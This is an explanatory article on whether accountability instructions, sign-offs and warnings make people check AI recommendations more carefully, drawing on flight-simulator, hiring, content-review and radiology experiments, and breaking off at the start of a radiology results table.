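# Accountability instructions and sign-off requirements in automated decision-making

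## What accountability instructions and sign-offs are meant to do

Many organisations use software to recommend decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, and have an employee approve the recommendations. Some give the employee an accountability instruction, which is a notice before the task that they will have to explain or justify how they did it. Others require a sign-off, an approval without which the software's output does not take effect. In both cases, organisations hope that people will examine the output more carefully if they expect to answer for the result.

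For example, a caseworker in a state benefits office might use an AI system that reads each application for food assistance, along with the pay slips and rent receipts, and recommends approval or rejection with a sentence of reasons. The caseworker can open the file, and she can accept the recommendation or change it. Either way, she signs under the words "I have reviewed this recommendation", and the office writes to the family.

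She is fictional, but her job resembles real ones. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes US states adopting AI to reduce caseloads. For instance, Florida's lawmakers included a system for checking food-assistance eligibility in the state's 2027 budget. Michigan already has an AI "case reader", built on a Google platform, for food-assistance applications, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

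### Four meanings of "responsible"

In everyday speech the caseworker is "responsible" for her decisions, and the word runs together four things that a designer has to keep apart.

An official is responsible for a decision, in the narrow sense, if making it is her job, and accountable for it if she has to explain herself to someone. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify her conduct, the forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in the definition because without it the actor is only passing on information. An official's forum might be a supervisor, an auditor or an appeal judge. It can judge how she reached the decision (process accountability) or how the decision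 turned out (outcome accountability).

Felt responsibility is the degree to which a person feels that she must answer for the outcome. A rule cannot create it directly. In *An accountability account*, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) reviewed research on a closely related concept, felt accountability, which is a person's expectation that some audience will evaluate her and reward or punish her for what it finds. They treat it as a state of mind, so two caseworkers under the same rule can feel quite different amounts of it. Legal liability is exposure to a legal claim or penalty.

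Any of the four can occur without the others. If the caseworker's job description makes the decision hers, but nobody reads her files and no family appeals, she has responsibility without accountability. If she clears part of a sick colleague's queue as a favour and an auditor asks her to defend one of those cases, she is accountable for a decision that was her colleague's responsibility. She may have only felt responsibility when she is troubled about a family that lost its benefits under a rule she applied correctly, though nobody will ever ask her about it. And where the law penalises false certification, she can be liable for a signature she gave without thinking, while regarding the decision as the computer's.

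### Automation bias

The mistakes that a sign-off should prevent have a name in the research on automation. Automation bias is relying on an automated aid in place of looking for and weighing other information. The caseworker shows it when she stops opening pay slips because the system has already read them. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, take over from earlier studies of airline pilots a division into two kinds of error:

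- An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A letter in the file reports a new baby, which should raise the family's benefit. The system raises no flag, and the caseworker signs the old amount.
- A commission error is following a wrong recommendation when better information contradicts it. The system counts one pay slip twice and recommends rejection. Both copies are in the file, and the caseworker rejects.

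An error counts as bias only if the contradicting evidence was available to the person who made it. If the file held no letter about the baby, the caseworker would still be wrong, but she would not be biased. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, which matters if an office is tempted to blame the person who signed for every missed mistake.

They also distinguish between people who never look at the contrary evidence and people who look but still follow the machine. They regard the first as something like negligence and the second as deference. A signature requirement that gets the caseworker to open the file addresses the negligence, but it may have no effect on a caseworker who sees two identical pay slips and concludes that the computer must have information she doesn't.

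### The devices

An accountability instruction is given before the work and may not require a signature. An example is "On Friday your supervisor will pick ten of this week's cases and ask how you decided them." *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis (Wilkins, 2019), tested a simple version with 40 people playing a simulation alongside an automated partner. Half were told that an interview would follow, and half that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources and ended with different scores, but they did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was Wilkins's measure of accountability. The evidence is thin, with so few people and a single question, but it suggests that people's conduct can differ even when their reported sense of accountability does not.

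According to *The Signature in Law*, a legal history, the main purpose of a signature is to give evidence that the signer approves a document's contents and accepts them as binding. People also sign merely to acknowledge, verify or witness a document, without agreeing to be bound by it. The caseworker's signature alone could therefore mean that the caseworker made the decision or only that they saw it.

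An attestation, a signed statement that something is true, removes some of that doubt. "I have reviewed this recommendation" is weak because almost any glance at the recommendation makes it true. "I compared the income figure with the pay slips" is stronger because the reviewer would know if it were false.

A named reviewer is the person an office records as responsible for checking a decision. The software can record her name automatically from her login, without any action by her. A second reviewer checks the same case before or after her, which adds another chance to catch errors and also gives each reviewer someone else to rely on. Offices often combine these devices. For example, a single form can name the caseworker, require her to attest, and include a warning to expect questions on Friday.

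### The chain from requirement to better decisions

If a sign-off is to improve decisions by changing what the signer does, four links have to hold:

1. The requirement raises felt responsibility.
2. Felt responsibility raises verification, which means checking the output against independent information before accepting it.
3. Verification catches errors.
4. Catching errors improves the decisions that reach the public.

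Any of them can fail while the signature on the form looks exactly as it should.

The legal theorist Lon Fuller argued in 1941 that formalities such as seals and notarisation make people feel more committed and act accordingly. Temple Law's *A Fuller Understanding of Contractual Commitment* reports a test of this idea on 2,000 people online. The experimenters paid participants to divide money between two strangers, added a formality for some of them, and then let everyone back out and keep part of the money. Formal contract language did not significantly help hold people to their commitments, but a token payment of between 25 cents and a dollar did. The experiment tested contract wording rather than professional signatures, but it is evidence against assuming that solemn words produce commitment.

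How responsible people feel also depends on whether they have a choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, the last of which ended in a crash whatever they chose. Everyone saw six possible actions, but for some participants an AI system greyed out all but four, two or one. People who could select only one action felt less responsible than the others, less knowledgeable and less like a cause of the crash. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. The participants were not trained overseers and the drone was not real, but the results fit a general finding about jobs reported by EBSCO, a reference publisher, that workers with more autonomy feel more responsible for results. A caseworker whose screen offers only "approve recommendation", or who needs a manager's consent for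 every override, has similarly little choice.

Workers say they check automated output when they feel responsible for it. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, participants described verifying AI output as necessary, especially when they had to answer to outsiders for the work. People tend to flatter themselves when describing their own habits, but there is also some experimental support. Wilkins cites studies, including a well-known flight-simulator experiment, in which accountable people made fewer omission and commission errors.

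People can also prepare for awkward questions in a way that takes less effort than checking. Hall and colleagues report that when people know what their audience prefers, they often pick the option that is easiest to defend. If the caseworker's supervisor tracks how often she departs from the system, agreeing with it is the safe choice, and she will be more inclined to agree the more she feels watched. People who learn that they must account for a decision only after making it tend to collect justifications for it. The recommendation can also influence what a person checks. A caseworker who has just read "reject: income above limit" looks for income when she opens the file. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can redistribute attention and confidence while formal authority stays with the person.

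Checking catches errors only if the checker has something to check against. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult questions about food-assistance rules. Some worked alone, while others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had chosen in advance which suggestions would be wrong. On the questions for which wrong suggestions existed, unaided caseworkers scored 38%, and a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, which most people could answer alone, it cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04).

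The participants in this experiment were advisers who help people apply, not officials who decide, and none of them signed anything. The researchers had also asked them not to look anything up, so they could check the suggestions only against their own knowledge. Reviewers in some real offices are similarly limited. A lawyer who sued over Arkansas's algorithm for home-care hours told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the staff could explain how it worked. An official there could have felt fully responsible and still have had no way to find the fault. An office can test whether its own reviewers find faults by using seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases, much as the researchers planted wrong suggestions.

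That leaves the step from caught errors to better decisions, which looks automatic and is not. A suspicious reviewer overturns good recommendations as well as bad ones. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones she overturns, and *f* the share of right ones she overturns. For a plain choice between approving and rejecting, her review makes decisions more accurate than the system alone only if

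*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer corrects 30 of those errors. If she also overturns 4% of the 950 correct recommendations, she adds 38 errors, and accuracy drops from 95% to 94.2%. The more accurate the system, the fewer correct recommendations she can overturn before her review lowers accuracy. Gosciak and colleagues saw losses of this kind when caseworkers scored only 65% on the hard questions even though every suggestion was correct. That was still far above the 22% they scored without help, so whether review improves decisions depends on whether it is compared with the system alone or with caseworkers alone.

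In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a system in Colorado that drafted follow-up questions for officials deciding unemployment claims, who could edit the drafts. The officials rated it highly, and its questions were much better than those in the office's historical records. But in a randomised trial, it improved neither quality nor speed compared with officials working unaided. Comparing its questions only with the historical records would have made the system look successful.

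Michigan's earlier system for detecting unemployment fraud shows that a human check can help and still be inadequate. An audit cited in *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) found that 93% of the software's accusations were wrong when no human was involved, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The two figures come from different sets of cases, so human review may not explain the whole difference. Even with review, a process that gets 44% of its fraud accusations wrong should not be in use.

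### Evidence and blame

A signature can serve three purposes. One is to change behaviour by warning signers to take care before committing themselves, which *The Signature in Law* calls the cautionary function. The other two are to supply evidence for a later inquiry and to settle who takes the blame, and neither requires the signer to behave differently.

An appeal judge can learn from a signature who approved the rejection, when, and in what capacity, but perhaps little else. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) warns of records that identify the signer but not the grounds she accepted. It argues that a signer really authorises a decision only if she can see the relevant uncertainty and is able in practice to change or refuse the decision. For the caseworker's signature to be useful at an appeal, the office would have to store with it what the system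 recommended, which documents she opened and why she agreed. That record would be worth having even if signing never made her more careful.

The purpose organisations are least likely to write down is having someone to blame. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for putting a human into an automated process, including correcting errors and giving the law or the public somebody to hold liable. They also describe a "stand-in" role, in which the person is there as proof that something has been done. They suspect that many human reviewers now fill this role, which is a risk wherever the law demands human review without saying what the human is meant to do. They think it can be legitimate to hold a reviewer responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A caseworker with two hundred files a day and no access to the pay slips may have the judgement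 but lacks the rest, yet signing would make her as easy to blame as a reviewer who had checked each file carefully.

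## Choosing what the reviewer answers for: the flight-simulator experiments

An office must decide which part of a caseworker's work she will answer for before it tells her that she is accountable. It could choose the number of files she closes, or whether the families on her list receive the right amount. Much of the evidence on this choice comes from a group around the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. In the 1990s, the group tested students and professional pilots in simulated cockpits with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes.

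### The simulated flight

For the task, each student sat at a computer with a joystick, a box of buttons and a screen divided into four parts, according to *Automation*, Linda Skitka's final report to NASA.

In the top right, a target circle drifted, and the student used the joystick to keep it lined up with a symbol for her own aircraft. This tracking task never stopped, and it took more steady attention than any other. In the bottom right, a pink square moved across a map. Whenever it passed a coloured triangle, called a waypoint, she pressed the button for that colour, as if she were radioing her position. The bottom left showed gauges whose pointers moved constantly but mostly stayed within a normal range. When a pointer entered a red zone, she had ten seconds to press that gauge's button before the pointer returned to normal. If three gauges went red together, she had to press a reset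 button instead. The top left showed messages from the aid, which announced these events and gave instructions on what to press.

In the first study, 80 students flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes each, half of them with the aid and half without. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, showed no message for six, and gave a wrong instruction, contradicted by the gauges or the map, for the other six.

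The researchers warned the students who had the aid that it could miss events and give bad advice, and told them that the instruments were always right. All of these students could later recall that the instruments were accurate. On average they underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were correct 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

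| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |
| Correct responses, the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 with no message | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |

Skitka also writes that students with the aid were 65% accurate on the six events it failed to announce. But the table shows that they missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41%, which makes their accuracy 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which covers the version of the study published in a journal in 1999, gives 41% for missed events with the aid, 3% without it, and 65% for wrong instructions followed. The 65% in the NASA report is therefore probably the commission error rate in the wrong place. The report's totals support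 this. Subtracting 83.03 from 88.67 leaves 5.64 correct responses on the twelve events the aid got wrong, which equals twelve minus the 2.44 missed events and the 3.92 wrong instructions followed.

In the table, students with the aid got five more events in a hundred right than students without it. But they averaged 88.67, only slightly better than the 88 they would have got by obeying every message and ignoring everything else. They corrected nearly half of the aid's twelve errors but got about five of the other 88 events wrong. In the inequality given earlier for when a review is worth having, *e* is 0.12, *c* is 0.47 and *f* is 0.056, so the inequality is narrowly satisfied, at 0.056 against 0.050.

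In a questionnaire afterwards, students who agreed that the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints had made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Aviation Today links the errors to social loafing, people's tendency to put in less effort when they share a task, and suggests that a computer can take the place of the other team member. If that is right, giving responsibility back to the person ought to reduce the errors. The correlation alone cannot establish this explanation, because a student who has spent an hour obeying the messages may well conclude afterwards that the aid was in charge.

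### Answering for accuracy

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published a follow-up experiment, "Accountability and automation bias", in 2000. They found that making people accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, reduced automation bias. This is the flight-simulator experiment that Wilkins cites.

Nobody can do well by either of those standards just by following the messages, since the messages are sometimes wrong. When they are, a student has to look at the gauges and the map to be accurate. A student who expected questions about her tracking would instead have a reason to watch the circle in the top right and neglect the gauges in the opposite corner. One who expected questions about her speed would do best to press the button as soon as a message appeared, which would lead to commission errors when the message was wrong. This argument is based on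 the layout of the task, but it explains why a designer should not expect accountability in general to increase checking, since people who feel accountable work harder at whatever they expect to be asked about.

Offices have their own versions of the tracking task. If the caseworker's supervisor asks every Friday how many files she closed, she is accountable for speed, whatever statement she signs. She may feel strong pressure to answer for her work, but that pressure discourages her from opening the pay slips.

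Even "accuracy" needs a definition. If the office tells her that she answers for whether each recommendation is correct, she will look for faults in what the system has written, such as the pay slip it counted twice. She has less reason to look for what it left out, such as the letter about the new baby. If she answers for whether the family receives the right amount on the evidence in the file, she is responsible for finding both mistakes. This second definition is closer to "overall performance" and covers omission errors as well as commission errors.

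Wilkins points out that in the earlier accountability experiments, the researcher posed as an authority figure and was present while people worked. People comply more with authority figures, so some of the improvement may have come from the researcher's presence rather than from people expecting to explain themselves. The effect may therefore be weaker in an office, where a caseworker's supervisor is usually not in the room.

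### Professional pilots

Students doing an unfamiliar task for course credit may respond to an instruction that professionals would ignore. Skitka and Mosier's group also tested pilots, who flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. According to Aviation Today, the researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could help them confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the warning system falsely signaled a fire, and virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

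These pilots knew the right procedure and agreed with it, so more knowledge of the rule could hardly have helped. Accountability might have helped. In an experiment with pilots, the researchers varied whether participants had to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. When the researchers went back through the data, they found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other cues, and made fewer errors.

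This pattern does not show that feeling responsible makes pilots check more, even if the instruction failed to produce that feeling, because the researchers randomly assigned only the instruction. Conscientiousness may lead some pilots both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, in which case an office could make everyone else feel accountable without getting any more checking. Checking could also produce the feeling, since a pilot who has just caught several false messages has good reason to say she takes responsibility for the automation. And because the researchers looked for the pattern after the main comparison had failed, it is more likely to be a coincidence than a predicted result would be.

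Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also report that, in two groups of participants, those who perceived themselves as accountable showed less automation bias. The same four researchers ran the pilot experiment, and this finding has the same weakness because it again links a perception to a behaviour.

The instruction's lack of a significant effect also has more than one possible explanation. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Or the pilots may already have felt so accountable that the instruction could add little. Airline pilots answer to a captain, an employer and a regulator, and they know that a bad decision could kill them, so a researcher's request for an explanation is minor by comparison. Students begin with almost no such accountability. If the second explanation is right, an accountability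 instruction should have the most effect on people who do not yet regard the decision as theirs, and little effect on experienced officials who do. None of these studies tested that directly.

When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see if the automation had been right. Reviewers' accounts of their own checking may therefore be unreliable, even when they are sincere. A pilot who shut down a healthy engine could sincerely state that she had confirmed the fire on other instruments. A caseworker who signs "I compared the income figure with the pay slips" could make the same mistake, so an office that wants to know whether she opened the pay slips should check the system's log.

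### A second person, an order to verify, and training

Besides making reviewers accountable, an organisation can put a second person on the case, order people to verify recommendations, or print a reminder next to each one. Skitka's group tested all three measures, along with training about automation bias, on the students' flight task. The experiment used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, on four trials with six opportunities for each kind of error.

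In each pair, one student was the pilot and did the tracking and all the button presses. The other was the co-pilot, who was supposed to help watch the screen while working through a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring events.

The training had three versions. In the ordinary version, the researchers told students they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map. In the second, they told students they must do so. In the third, they explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and described omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. They also told these students to verify every instruction. Separately, half of the crews saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

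Nothing reduced omission errors, of which crews made 1.85 on average. Commission errors averaged 3.25, and only the training made a significant difference to them:

| Training | Commission errors, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told about the two kinds of error, and to verify | 2.59 |

Neither the second crew member nor the on-screen prompt made a significant difference to either kind of error. The published abstract by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reports the same result for pairs and for training. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, which makes this a hard test of whether a second person helps, but a colleague who reviews files between other duties is not much better placed.

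Skitka concludes that the order to verify had no effect, but the results are also consistent with the order preventing about one commission error in six opportunities. The 96 crews were divided among three kinds of training, with about 32 in each, and individual scores varied widely. The gap of 0.53 errors between "could" and "must" is only a little larger than its standard error, a measure of how much such a gap would vary by chance. Even if the order helped, crews told they must verify still followed more than half of the wrong instructions.

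The trained crews did better than those with ordinary instructions by about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Skitka reports that they also did significantly better than the "must verify" crews, but by the spread of scores she gives, that gap is only about one and a half standard errors. So it is less certain how much of the improvement came from learning about the two errors and how much from the order to verify that came with the training. The trained crews still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

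Verification has been hard to increase in other settings too. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* studied software that warns clinicians about prescribing errors. It found the same two kinds of error as the flight-simulator experiments, and concluded that the remedies tested so far, including those aimed at verification, had little success. As in the simulator, the software helped a great deal when its alerts were right.

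The training may have worked only on commission errors because those errors come with a message, which gives a student who has learned to distrust messages a moment to look at the gauge. To catch an omission error, which comes with no message, she has to keep scanning the instruments unprompted while she steers with the joystick, and a few sentences before the flight will not keep her doing that. Similarly, a caseworker signs when the system produces a recommendation, so signing can prompt her to question what the recommendation contains, but it does not alert her to the letter that the system passed over.

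### Whether people look at the evidence

The students' commission errors could have come from negligence or deference, the two causes that Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish. Skitka used three written scenarios, about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant, to try to find out which.

In each of 18 scenarios, participants read what an automated system recommended and what the ordinary gauges indicated, and chose which to follow. Skitka gave each source a stated reliability of 99%, 80% or 50%, and also varied how much was at risk. These participants were shown the gauge readings, whereas the students in the simulator had to look for them.

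Under these conditions the bias disappeared, and no scenario showed a consistent preference for the computer. In the aeroplane scenario, where both sources recommended some action, people generally followed the more reliable one. Skitka concludes that the students in the simulator made commission errors because they acted on the message before consulting the gauges. She calls this the most encouraging news in her report, because it is easier to get people to notice information than to change how they weigh it.

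In the other two scenarios, people instead leaned towards action when one source recommended doing something and the other recommended doing nothing. In the nuclear scenario, on a scale from +1 (always follow the computer) to −1 (always follow the gauges), the average was +0.36 when the computer recommended shutting down the reactor and −0.38 when the gauges did. The preference was stronger when failing to shut down could release radiation. In the car scenario, people preferred to pull over, unless they were in a neighbourhood where stopping was dangerous. Accountability could make this bias worse. If an automated system flags a benefits claim as possible fraud, and the caseworker expects to be questioned if she ignores the flag, opening an investigation may seem safer even when she sees no reason for one in the file.

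Written scenarios leave out most of what makes checking hard. The participants had no joystick to hold and no ten-second limit, and they knew exactly how reliable each source was, which a caseworker rarely does. Skitka's result shows that people do not automatically defer to a computer when they know it is less reliable than the alternative, but it leaves open how they behave when they have to guess which is more reliable.

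### Other aids and other tasks

Two later experiments by other researchers used different tasks. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 undergraduates search for targets in a simulated combat task, where they could mistakenly fire on their own side or fail to identify an enemy. An automated aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and some of the students were accountable for their performance. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

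The result suggests that accountability protects people from a bad aid. Accountable students may have checked for themselves and so depended less on the quality of the advice. They may also have simply ignored the aid, which would help when it is wrong 40% of the time and hurt when it is nearly always right. Most organisations would not knowingly keep a system that was wrong that often, so the finding applies best to a system whose faults have not yet been discovered. The sample was also small for an experiment that varied two things at once, with about 13 students in each of the four combinations if each student took part in only one.

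The experiment in Wilkins's thesis appears to be the one later published in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021). It was designed to remove the authority figure, so the researcher posed as an assistant who knew little about the study. Half of the 40 participants learned from a training slide to expect an interview with a subject-matter expert. To convince the other half that nobody was collecting data, the researcher said that a hard drive had failed and left an unplugged one beside the computer.

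The participants then ran a simulated hospital for 16 minutes, treating patients with a limited supply of doctors, nurses and surgeons. A computer agent ran a second hospital, and each side could lend staff to the other. Participants who expected an interview lent staff 13.9 times on average, against 9.25 for the others. As a result, the agent's hospital treated more patients (58.0 against 53.2) and their own treated fewer (79.6 against 82.6). The combined total was slightly but not significantly higher in the accountable group, and that group did not report significantly more effort or mental demand.

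Expecting an interview changed what people did even though nobody in the room seemed to be in charge. They shifted effort from their own hospital to their partner's, possibly because generosity seemed easier to defend in an interview, but the two hospitals together did about as well as before. The task had no wrong advice to catch, so it cannot show whether accountability reduces automation bias without an authority figure present. The comparison group believed that nobody was recording anything, so the difference might come from the interview or just from knowing that a record existed. An office that already logs every decision would get only the effect of the interview by adding one.

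### From the simulator to the office

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, still lists accountability among the conditions on which automation bias "appears" to depend. The caution is reasonable, partly because most of the participants in these experiments were students and the groups were small.

Checking was unusually easy in the simulator. The gauges were on the same screen as the message, they were always right, and reading one took a second or two. A caseworker who wants to check an income figure has to open several documents, some of them illegible, and work out which month each pay slip covers. If she has time for ten such checks a day and forty files to sign, making her accountable for accuracy will not get all forty checked. The simulator results are therefore closer to the most that accountability could achieve than to what an office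 should expect.

Errors were also frequent in the experiments. Students with the aid met twelve in little more than an hour, after being warned that errors would occur. If a system is wrong in one case out of a hundred, a reviewer who signs forty files a day would go for days without seeing an error, and each of those days would teach her that checking is a waste of time. An instruction that keeps a student alert for an hour would have to counteract that experience for months. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect of an accountability instruction lasts, or how often an organisation would have to renew it.

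## Telling people they are responsible for an AI-assisted decision

Students in a flight simulator showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their accuracy. An office is unlikely to interview caseworkers about every file, but it can easily add a paragraph to their instructions saying they are responsible for the decision. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested such a paragraph on people choosing job applicants.

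### Choosing applicants from a flawed dashboard

The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, sat in a university computer room and imagined that they worked in human resources. Only ten had any experience in the field. The participants chose five of ten applicants for each of two posts, head of a marketing department and manager of a psychosocial facility, with at most ten minutes per post.

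An AI dashboard rated each applicant's suitability on its opening screen. From there, participants could open a page about each applicant, more detailed pages on education, abilities and personality, and the transcript of a chat in which the applicant had answered a personality questionnaire. The researchers planted three mistakes for each post. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and it underrated one because it had not recognised the academic title "Magister". Participants could finish quickly by trusting the opening screen, but they could find the mistakes only on the applicants' pages.

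All participants read a short description of the dashboard, and a control group read nothing else. The responsibility group also read that the dashboard did not make the final decision, and that Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision. These participants then read, "This means that you are obligated to verify the dashboard's assessment," and that they were responsible for the selection and would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

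A third group instead read that the system extracted information from the applications and that an algorithm compared it with the job requirements. They also read a warning that "errors might occur" in similar systems, so it was essential to verify the assessment by "checking all relevant information".

Both texts therefore told people to verify. The responsibility text cited a legal duty and the possibility of being questioned, while the warning gave a reason to think the ratings might be wrong.

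### Feeling responsible without checking more

After the task, participants rated how far they agreed that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible for the decision under the GDPR. On a 5-point scale, the responsibility group averaged 3.50 and the control group 2.64. The software's record of what people opened looked different:

| Average per participant | Control | Responsibility | Warning |
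|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages visited, first post | 8.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Detail pages visited, second post | 8.4 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| Seconds on chat transcripts, second post | 15 | 18 | 32 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first post (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second post (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.39 |

The responsibility group did not differ significantly from the control group on any measure of checking or in the applicants it chose. If the questionnaire is accurate, the instruction made participants feel more responsible, but this did not lead them to check more. A caseworker could likewise accept that she is responsible for the decision about the family's benefits and still see no need to open the pay slips, because she has had no reason to suspect that the system misreads them.

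The questionnaire results may be misleading, however. The statement participants were given combined three claims: that they had checked, that they felt responsible, and that the GDPR was why. Only the responsibility group had read about the GDPR in its instructions, so its members could have agreed more readily without feeling more responsible. They were also the most likely to say that they had checked because they felt responsible, although they had checked little more than people who had read no such instruction. Their accounts of their own checking were unreliable, as were the memories of the pilots who recalled cues that had never appeared.

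The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. For the first post, the responsibility group visited 2.15 more detail pages than the control group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.90 fewer to 8.20 more. That range includes 6.86, the increase in the warned group. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in experiments expect someone to evaluate them anyway, so an instruction would add little. The same may have happened with the pilots.

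*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) examines the same link for AI-generated text in six experiments with 1,370 people. In the first, 200 participants played employees of a marketing agency and accepted or rejected four AI-written posts for a clothes shop. Two posts contradicted the client's brief, one by saying that the shop never closed and the other by promising free shipping on every order. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly, submit it to their manager and justify their decisions. The others read that basic verification was enough and that no manager would review the posts.

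The stricter instruction raised felt accountability from 5.63 to 6.07 on a 7-point scale. People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, meaning they neglected to check. Each extra point of complacency raised the odds of accepting the two wrong posts by about 75% and 60% respectively. Complacency made no significant difference to whether people accepted the two correct posts, so careful people were not just rejecting everything.

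Le and Kunz's analysis cannot establish their conclusion that a lack of accountability is the main driver of complacency. They assigned the instruction at random, but their regressions use how accountable participants said they felt, so conscientiousness could explain the link, as it could among the pilots who reported feeling accountable. Felt accountability was also significantly related to accepting wrong posts only indirectly, through reported complacency. The same was true in a second experiment with 160 retail workers, and in a third where the instruction raised felt accountability much further, from 3.56 to 6.32. The regressions do not compare how many wrong posts each group accepted, so they cannot show whether the instruction prevents errors.

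A later experiment in the series varied the workload and the complexity of the procedure. Participants processed a refund request using an AI-generated report that failed to mention a missing charger. If they didn't catch this, they made an omission error. The link between low felt accountability and complacency was strongest among people who had read a long, detailed procedure and been told that other urgent tasks were waiting. In the other three combinations of workload and complexity, the link was not clearly different from zero. Accountability may therefore matter most when reviewers are busy, but these participants only imagined being busy.

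### Warning people that the system errs

The people Kupfer and colleagues had warned opened nearly twice as many detail pages as the control group for the first post and spent twice as long on the transcripts for the second. Both differences were significant. But the researchers made eighteen comparisons (time, clicks and pages at three depths of the dashboard for each of two posts), and only four showed a significant increase.

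The warning changed where people looked more than how long they looked. On the first post, the average times on the applicants' pages, detail pages and transcripts added up to 231 seconds for the warned group and 310 for the control group. On the second post, the totals were almost equal, at 337 and 344. The significant increases in checking on the second post were all in the transcripts, where nobody could have found the planted mistakes.

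That may partly explain why the warned group did not choose better applicants. The task was also easy. Every group averaged more than four out of five, which left little room to improve. People who looked longer at the applicants' pages tended to choose better, but this may be because diligent people do both. The warned group still rated its own decisions at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 in the control group. Anyone relying on these self-ratings would have concluded that the warning improved decisions, although the reviewers' actual choices showed no improvement.

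Warnings had a clearer effect on decisions in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), where participants could see the evidence for themselves. They played clinicians and sorted tissue images by whether dark or light cells were more numerous, which supposedly revealed an invented disease. A simulated AI system suggested an answer for each image and consistently made the same kind of mistake. In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that the system was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some nothing about its accuracy. Those who read the 20% figure followed fewer of the system's wrong suggestions, although both figures describe the same accuracy.

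A general warning about AI errors and biases also helped in a second experiment, where it made people less likely to repeat the system's mistakes on a further 25 images they sorted alone. A third experiment added people who worked without AI from the start. They made fewer errors than those who had both the AI and the warning, so the warning removed only part of the harm. People could do this task well by themselves, so bad advice could make their results much worse. This is less true of benefits rules, which caseworkers often get wrong unaided.

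### When agreeing is the safest answer

Accountable people often pick the option that is easiest to defend. By keeping the system's answer on file, an organisation can make agreeing with the system the easiest choice to defend, even without any instruction.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In the first session the radiologists worked alone. In the other three, the experimenter read out a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" that supposedly came from an AI program. The researchers had chosen the verdicts themselves and made twelve of them wrong, labelling four cancers normal and eight cancer-free images abnormal.

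In one session, the radiologists learned that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would not be saved. In the last session the results would again stay on file, and a box marked the suspicious area whenever the verdict was "abnormal". On the twelve images with wrong verdicts, the results were:

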